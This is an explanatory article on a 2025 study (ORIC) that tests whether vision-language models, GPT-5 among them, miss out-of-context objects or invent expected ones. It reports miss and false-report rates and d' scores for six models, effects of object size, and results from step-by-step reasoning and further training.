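Context can cause a model that answers in words to miss an object that is out of place or to report an expected object that isn't there. Researchers call the second mistake object hallucination. The POPE test uses yes-or-no questions about which objects are present in 500 COCO pictures, but many of the questions are easy for current models.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, showed this with 50 of POPE's questions. They kept the pictures and correct answers but asked about different objects. For a picture of a baseball field, for instance, they asked about a vehicle in the scene instead of a bat. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, had F1 scores (averaged over the two answers) between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones. Guessing would give about 50.

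Visual difficulty could help explain the drop, since a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. Li and colleagues argue that it cannot because the pictures are the same, but the objects being compared are different.

Their main test, ORIC-Bench, has 1,000 questions whose answer is yes and 1,000 whose answer is no. For the yes questions, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a COCO picture and asked whether each smaller object was likely to appear with them. The objects it rated unlikely became candidates for questions. For the no questions, they used CLIP to find absent objects that seemed to fit the picture. A check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

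The table shows how often six models missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. The last column, $d'$, is calculated from the other two. Biederman and colleagues used it to separate people's ability to detect objects from their willingness to say yes.

| Model | Missed unexpected objects | Invented expected objects | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 11–13% | about 1.7 |
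| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% | 1.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% | 1.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8.3% | 44.9% | 1.5 |
| OWLv2 | 36.9% | 18.6% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 has a range because its published scores are inconsistent. The last two models are detectors that accept the name of any object. Grounding DINO missed the fewest objects but reported the most that weren't there. Its $d'$ is the same as InternVL3's, so much of the difference between the two lies in how readily they report an object. Llama 3.2 (11B) reported no absent objects only because it answered no to every question.

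Qwen3-VL-8B, with about 8 billion adjustable values, did as well as GPT-5 and better than LLaVA-1.6, an older model with 13 billion, so size is clearly not decisive here. The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-5, because GPT-5 itself labeled which objects were unexpected. If it uses the same expectations when it processes a picture, it will miss those objects more often than other models. CounterAnimal has the same problem, although here GPT-5 labeled the objects from their names, without the pictures. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its results may not hold for later models.

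Small objects explain part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues grouped the objects by size, GPT-5 found 67.9% of the small ones and 84.3% of the large ones in ORIC-Bench, compared with 78.2% and 94.3% in POPE. Its score was about 10 points lower on ORIC-Bench at both sizes, which suggests that something besides size made those objects harder to find. A likely cause is that they appear with objects they aren't usually seen with, but the two tests ask about different objects, which may also differ in how visible they are.

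People make fewer mistakes about unusual scenes when they have more time to look, but asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step before answering slightly lowered its F1, from 79.6 to 78.5. Further training on 600 similar questions, with rewards for correct answers, raised F1 to 82.8. The trained model invented objects in 10.2% of cases, down from 15.3%, but still missed 24.1% of the unexpected objects, down from 25.5%.
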